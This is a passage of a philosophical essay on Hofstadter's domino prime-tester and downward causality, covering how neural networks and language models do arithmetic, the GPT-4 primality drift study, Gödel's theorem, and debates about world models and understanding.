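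How well the network finds GCDs depends on whether the base has small factors. Going from base 30 to base 31, which is prime, cut the number of correct GCDs from 27 to 2. Primality fits that comparison, but using it as the explanation would lead to wrong predictions for other bases. The base-2 network did better than the base-31 network, although 2 is also prime. Base 2,021 is composite (43 × 47), yet its network took more than a hundred rounds of training to detect a factor of 2, and longer to detect 3.

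The rules also stop working under different training. In Charton's usual examples, small GCDs were far more common than large ones. When he made all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common, the base-10 network still sorted pairs by whether 2, 4, 5 and so on divided them both, but its answer for each group kept changing. Over three successive rounds of training, it answered 1, then 11 or 19, then 73 for pairs with no common factor of 2 or 5. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81 percent to 6 percent in a single round. Arithmetic still explained which pairs got the same answer, but it no longer explained what that answer was. In the usual training, the network settled on 1 for this group because 1 was by far the most common correct answer among the group's training examples.

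Charton inferred all this from the networks' inputs and outputs, without examining their internals. His rules predict the networks' behaviour extremely well, but removal tests could still overturn his account of how they check the digits.

### How language models add

Language models learn to add from general text, and researchers' descriptions of how they do it seem to conflict. Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that the models have no general procedure and rely on a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result in a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit it. Together these neurons usually produce the right sum, though none does so alone.

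By contrast, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models use a version of the clock. These models represent each number as a point on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, which records both the number's size and its position on a circle. Some of the middle layers combine the helices of the two inputs into the helix of their sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. At some layers, a formula with nine parameters described the activity better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

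Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. If the first pathway narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, exactly one of them ends in 5, so the two results together give 95.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is responding to a position on a circle with ten places, and one that responds to sums in the nineties is responding to size. It may be that "heuristics" describes single neurons and "trigonometry" describes the pattern they form together. The disagreement is over whether that pattern is regular enough to count as one algorithm. If it is, changing the helix should change the answer predictably for every sum,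 including those where particular heuristics fail.

Mathematics explains why partial results can combine to give a right answer, but it doesn't determine which partial results a model uses. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research by Feucht and colleagues on how the model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. A circle with twelve places would give the answer in one step, but the model reuses its mechanism for ordinary addition, which has circles with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 places, all suited to decimal numbers.

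### "Is 17077 prime?"

In July 2023, Fortune (2023) and other outlets reported that ChatGPT had become worse at mathematics. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou had asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 questions such as "Is 17077 prime?" According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version correctly identified 97.6 percent of 500 primes, and the June version only 2.4 percent.

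The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they describe repeating the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version called nearly all of these prime too, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version could tell primes from composites, but the default answer had changed from "prime" to "composite".

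The March version correctly answered "yes" to 17,077, but the fact that 17,077 is prime doesn't explain that answer. A composite number such as 17,063, which is 113 × 151, would almost certainly have got the same answer. The output hardly depended on the number, whereas the four-loop domino machine at least responds to some divisors.

GPT-4's written working made the mistake easy to miss. For 19,997, the March version's output listed 33 possible divisors and ended with the claims that none of them divides the number and that it is prime, but it showed no divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a remainder for each divisor would have been clear evidence of real checking, but they admit that intermediate cases are unclear.

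Wrong answers can have equally unmathematical explanations. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a model denies that 10463 is prime and factors it as 103 × 101, which is actually 10403. The researchers traced the error to the chunks "104" and "63" appearing with the word "prime". When they put the same digits into a meaningless sentence about a telephone number, the model again produced a false factorisation containing 103.

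Later tests include composites that look like primes. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), for example, includes 2²⁷ − 1 alongside primes of similar form. A correct "no" for that number could have more than one explanation. A model might find a divisor by trial, or it might use the theorem that 2ⁿ − 1 is never prime when *n* is composite. In the second case, its answer depends on 27 being composite, and it can reach that answer without finding any divisor of the larger number.

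*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests models that can pass questions about whether a number is prime to a small program called is_prime, instead of working out the answer themselves. When a model does this and repeats the result, "because 17077 is prime" explains its "yes" much as the primality of 641 explains why Hofstadter's domino stays upright, since the system now includes a working prime tester. A model that answers directly may instead be recalling a list of primes from its training text, like the cheat who looked up 641 in a table.

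The model's final "yes" looks the same whether or not it came from the program, but an experimenter can tell the two cases apart by making the program return "false" for 17077. If the model still outputs "yes", its answer didn't come from the program.

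## What does the argument imply about minds and understanding?

In *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter uses the dominoes to prepare for a point about the brain. Soon after describing them, he imagines that someone can monitor any nerve cell in his head while he listens to music. The observer asks why neuron number 45826493842 never seems to fire. One answer is that the neurons feeding into it never fire together. Hofstadter considers this as correct and as useless as saying that a domino stands because its neighbour does. He prefers the answer that he doesn't care for the style of Fats Domino, the American rock and roll pianist.

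Hofstadter adds that no single neuron controls a taste. Many neurons contribute to it, like voters in a national election. This is sensible neuroscience, but it weakens the comparison between neurons and dominoes. In a working prime tester, every domino in the divisor stretch stays up whenever the row has a prime number of dominoes. A neuron is more like one voter. A government's unpopularity explains why it lost, but not why one particular supporter stayed at home, since she may have had flu. Similarly, Hofstadter's dislike of Fats Domino explains why he turns the record off better than it explains why one neuron doesn't fire. That neuron might fire next year even if his taste hasn't changed, so explaining why it didn't fire may require mentioning the local wiring after all.

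It also matters what the taste consists in. The row has a prime number of dominoes before anything happens in the divisor stretch, so its primality doesn't consist in what happens there. But if disliking Fats Domino partly consists in neurons like this one staying silent, then using the dislike to explain the silence is partly circular, like explaining a dark hall by saying that every light in the house is off. Hofstadter's answer works better if the taste is a lasting feature of the brain's connections, formed over years of listening, and the silence during one song is one of its effects.

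### Which claim does the mind need?

Hofstadter might have grown up loving Fats Domino, and a year of listening might still change his taste, but nothing could make 641 composite. His musical taste therefore corresponds to the contingent claim about the input row rather than the arithmetical claim about 641.

This helps anyone who wants to show that mental states affect what bodies do. By Woodward's test, the taste is a cause if changing it would change what Hofstadter does. They don't have to explain how a timeless truth could act on nerve cells. Kim's exclusion argument still needs an answer, but the replies that rely on difference-making don't involve numbers. A proof that numbers exist and explain what dominoes do would not show that desires move anyone's arm.

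An arithmetical fact can also help explain what a brain does when it does the same job as the domino computer. If a woman divides 641 in her head by the nine primes below its square root and then says "prime", the primality of 641 belongs in the explanation of what she says, just as it belongs in the explanation of what the domino does. A dislike of Fats Domino's music, by contrast, has no theorem in its explanation.

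### A table of marbles

Dominoes don't represent anything outside their network unless someone interprets them, so Hofstadter needed another model for thought. He used the careenium, which he had introduced 25 years before the book in *Who shoves whom around inside the careenium?* (Hofstadter, 1982), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

The "careenium" is a frictionless table covered with countless tiny magnetic marbles that never stop moving. Marbles that meet slowly can stick together, forming large clusters that constantly lose and gain a few marbles at their edges. The table's walls flex slightly when someone touches them or a breeze blows. This changes how the marbles bounce, which gradually shifts the nearest clusters. One cluster might always react to breezes and another to sharp blows, so anyone who could read the clusters could tell what had happened outside. Hofstadter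 calls the marbles "simms" and the clusters "simmballs", a pun on "symbols".

He then describes two ways of watching the table. From close up, the marbles rush about, bouncing off and pushing clusters that hardly seem to move. If we step back and speed up the film, the marbles blur into a grey background, and the clusters move around and push and trigger one another in an order that makes sense in terms of what they stand for, as when one idea reminds a person of another. Asked which view is true, Hofstadter answers that what pushes what depends on the level we choose.

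He goes further when he says that, at one level, the *meanings* of the clusters push other clusters around. On his account, a cluster means "breeze" because it reliably tracks breezes. If a second table had different walls, identical clusters on it could track sharp blows instead. They would then mean something different, but they would push their neighbours in exactly the same way. Once a cluster's physical make-up is fixed, its meaning makes no further difference to the push, just as the meaning of the words Dretske's soprano sings makes no difference to whether her voice shatters the glass.

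Meaning can still help explain why a table is arranged as it is. Hofstadter asks readers to imagine that such tables evolved by competing to survive. A table might then close a shutter in response to its "breeze" cluster because earlier tables that did so survived more often. In Dretske's terms, the cluster would be the triggering cause of the response, and its link with breezes would be part of the structuring cause.

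### Do the details of a brain cancel out?

The distant view is useful only if the details of the marbles don't matter much. Hofstadter supports this with a memory of being eight and falling in love with a Chopin étude the first time he heard it on his parents' record player. If his mother had lowered the needle a millisecond later, all the air molecules in the room would have moved differently, but he would have heard the same music.

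In *Strange Ways*, a review of the book for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Cass doubts that this sort of example tells us much about brains. A brain has around 100 billion neurons, about a trillion times fewer than the molecules in a whiff of gas, so the details may not average out as they do in a gas. He gives the example of chip designers, who for years could think only about logic gates, until they packed the components so tightly that the messy physics of the materials began to interfere.

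This is a good objection to comparing brains with gases, but averaging over huge numbers isn't the only way to make details irrelevant. The domino computer has far fewer parts than a brain, and its details are mostly irrelevant because a builder chose pieces that either fall or stay up. Evolution and learning might have made brains similarly tolerant of small differences. The monkey recordings that List and Menzies discussed suggest some tolerance, at least in intentions to reach for something. Only further experiments can show how far this extends to tastes, beliefs and memories.

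### Downward causality

Hofstadter puts his claim about the dominoes most strongly in chapter 12, where he says that the primality of 641 is what "most truly topples" the dominoes of the prime stretch. He calls this downward causality. He concludes that the most efficient way to think about brains, and for most purposes the truest, is to see ideas and desires as pushing the microscopic parts around.

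Most of the chapter is about a result in logic. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* set out axioms and rules that mathematicians hoped would be enough to prove every truth about whole numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to translate statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He used it to construct a formula that, once decoded, means that this very formula has no proof in the system. The rest follows quickly:

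1. If the formula had a proof, it would be false, because it means that it has none.
2. The system would then have proved something false.
3. If the system never proves anything false, the formula has no proof.
4. That is what the formula means, so it is true.

Hofstadter compares this to explorers who know from one photograph of a mountain's summit, without trying any route, that nobody can ever climb it. Mathematicians normally work upwards from the axioms to find out whether they can prove something, but here they work downwards from what the formula means. He infers that the meaning has a kind of causal power that determines whether a proof exists.

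Gödel's example improves on the dominoes in one respect, because its high-level argument establishes something that no step-by-step search could. A person could follow every wave in the run with 641 to its end, but nobody could finish checking the infinitely many possible proofs. However, nothing happens in Gödel's example, so no event in it causes another, and nobody can change the formula's meaning while keeping everything else about it the same. Abbott's term "downward entailment" therefore fits it much better than "downward causality". The lack of a proof is also a necessary truth, like the primality of 641, so it is a poor model for desires, which come and go.

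### Did Hofstadter abandon his own argument?

In his Physics World review, David Deutsch complains that Hofstadter "eventually disowns the argument". He cites Hofstadter's claim that consciousness cannot "push material stuff around" because physical law alone is enough to determine what that stuff does. Deutsch later repeated the charge, applying the same quotation to minds and saying that Hofstadter had concluded that the "I" is an illusion.

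The quotation comes from chapter 22, where Hofstadter asks dualists a series of awkward questions. Dualists, as he uses the word, believe that consciousness comes from something over and above physical law. He capitalizes their "Consciousness" to distinguish it from his own version, which is a pattern of activity in a brain. He asks, for example, how a "dollop" of this nonphysical essence could push matter around without conflicting with physical law. This is consistent with chapter 3, where he denies that any extra force acts on the dominoes.

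Deutsch would have found better evidence in chapter 20, a dialogue between Strange Loop #641, who believes the book's ideas, and Strange Loop #642, who doubts them. The believer describes the "I" as a hallucination perceived by a hallucination. The doubter asks why he always treats the particle view as the true one, when physicists readily switch between two descriptions of a gas. The believer answers that the other view involves "magical thinking", such as having two kinds of causality, upward and downward. But in chapter 12, Hofstadter had recommended downward causality as the truest way to think about brains.

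The doubter calls the believer inconsistent for having preferred the explanation of the domino that mentions the primeness of 641. The believer concedes the point and admits that his position is somewhat ironic and that the strict scientific view can be useless even when it is correct.

So Deutsch chose the wrong passage but identified a real tension. "Disowns" is still too strong, because the believer never denies that primality gives the better explanation. He does give up the suggestion that high-level causes are as real as low-level ones. Deutsch thinks whatever our best explanations mention is real, so for him this amounts to giving up the argument. Hofstadter doesn't accept that rule, and he calls the "I" both an indispensable explanatory device and a distortion.

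It is less clear that Hofstadter can compare the "I" both with the dominoes and with his favourite example of an illusion. He once squeezed a box of envelopes and thought he felt a marble inside, but he was feeling many aligned layers of paper and glue. The row of dominoes, by contrast, does have a prime number of pieces. If the "I" is a large pattern in the brain that affects what a person does, it resembles the row and is no more an illusion than the temperature of a gas. The illusion may be the belief that the "I" is one solid thing with a power of its own, separate from the neurons. This reading fits most of the book, but not the remark about magical thinking.

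### What about experience?

Hofstadter's "strange loop" is a brain's representation of itself. A person acts, perceives the results, and sorts them into categories that include "I", and this changes what she does next. He thinks consciousness is such a loop in a brain that has enough categories.

Deutsch replies in the Physics World review that Gödel's formulas refer to themselves but are not conscious, and that most of his own conscious thoughts are not about himself. Hofstadter would agree that self-reference isn't enough. A camera pointed at its own screen produces a loop of images, but he says it perceives nothing because it has no symbols. He also refused to credit an "I" to Stanley, a robot car that had crossed the Nevada desert by itself, although it constantly monitored its own progress. He thinks such systems lack a stock of concepts that can grow without limit. This answers Deutsch's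 point about the formulas, but it doesn't explain why a system with such a stock should feel anything.

The domino argument doesn't tell us which systems have experiences, because it is about which level best explains behaviour. Hofstadter discusses David Chalmers's thought experiment in which two machines are identical down to the last particle, but one has feelings and the other has none. Both would behave the same way. If "he doesn't care for Fats Domino" describes how someone tends to react to certain records, it would explain the unfeeling machine's behaviour just as well as the other's.

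Hofstadter thinks the unfeeling twin is impossible. He compares consciousness in a sophisticated brain to a racing car's power, which comes with the engine and isn't an optional extra like a power moonroof. He may be right. But we can work out from an engine's design why it is powerful, and from the dominoes' layout why a certain piece stays up, while nobody has yet worked out from an arrangement of symbols why purple looks the way it does.

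Deutsch proposes that anyone who claims to understand consciousness should be able to use that understanding to write an artificial intelligence program. He thinks Hofstadter fails this test. The test can only rule out understanding, however. Engineers train neural networks without knowing which algorithms the networks will follow, so building a clever program wouldn't show that anyone understood consciousness.

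### Can a system track every domino and understand nothing?

Gupta and Pruthi apply the example to the question of what it would take for an AI system to understand something. Many researchers look inside neural networks for *world models*, which are internal representations that track objects, their states, and the rules by which those states change. In one experiment, a language model learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves, and researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. Some people take such results as evidence that these systems understand the world.

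Gupta and Pruthi argue that understanding doesn't consist in having a world model, though they don't deny that AI systems can understand things. A system with a perfect world model of the domino computer could track which pieces were standing at each moment and predict what each would do next, including that the divisor stretch would stay up. But they argue that no amount of tracking would reveal the concept of primality, which makes sense of the whole pattern.

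They consider an obvious reply, that the system could also track primality by having a state for "641 is prime" connected to the states of the dominoes. They answer that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because whenever someone found a kind of understanding that a world model lacked, the theory's defenders could add another state. The theory would then reduce to the circular claim that "world models can capture understanding if we put understanding into the states".

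They are right that prediction isn't enough for understanding. A system that could only simulate the dominoes would have to run 643 from the beginning, and it would not identify that the divisor stretch stays up for the same reason as with 641. But knowing about primality isn't enough either. When glue disables the loop for 11, the divisor stretch wrongly stays up for 649, which isn't prime. A system that used only the rule "it stays up for primes" would predict a fall, while one that tracked every domino would predict the result correctly. Someone who understands the machine can handle both cases, because she knows how the layout makes the result depend on divisors.

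The charge of unfalsifiability is only partly fair. World-model researchers have always had to choose a level of description. As Gupta and Pruthi point out, a model of a board game tracks the squares and not the grain of the wood. Tracking whether the number of dominoes in the row is prime is a similar choice, and this is a genuine state because it can change from one run to the next. The fact that 641 is prime never changes, so it belongs among the rules, which their definition of a world model already includes.

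A specific claim about such a state is also testable. If researchers think that an AI system watching the machine has a state for "the row is prime", they can use an interchange intervention to copy that state from a run with 641 into a run with 649. If they are right, the system should then predict that the divisor stretch will stay up. The sweeping claim that all understanding consists in some world model or other would be hard to refute. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted redescriptions showed that this danger is real, so defenders of world models need to say in advance what may count as a state.

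Gupta and Pruthi have a stronger example in mathematical proof, where the states are abstract already. They quote the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people aren't satisfied by checking that every step of a proof is correct, and also want to know why the steps come in that order. Their most striking case is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that primes like Halpern's 4373, which leave remainder 1 on division by 4, are sums of two squares. For the prime 13, it works like this:

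1. List every way to write 13 as *x*² + 4*yz* with positive whole numbers. There are three, and as (*x*, *y*, *z*) they are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1).
2. Zagier gives a rule that pairs off these triples. It pairs the second with the third and leaves the first alone. For any prime of this kind, it leaves exactly one triple alone, so the total is always odd.
3. Now pair the triples differently, by swapping *y* and *z*. Because the total is odd, at least one triple must be left alone, and in that triple *y* equals *z*.
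4. Here it is (3, 1, 1), so 13 is 3² + 4 × 1 × 1, which is 3² + 2².

By the same argument, 641 must be a sum of two squares, and it equals 25² + 4². Primality matters in step 2. If Zagier's rule leaves a triple unchanged, then *x* equals *y*, so the number is *x* × (*x* + 4*z*). A prime can be factorised this way only if *x* is 1. A system that tracked only whether each step followed from the previous ones could confirm the proof without identifying step 2 as important. It also couldn't explain why anyone would think of listing those triples, a question that puzzles many mathematicians who have checked the proof.
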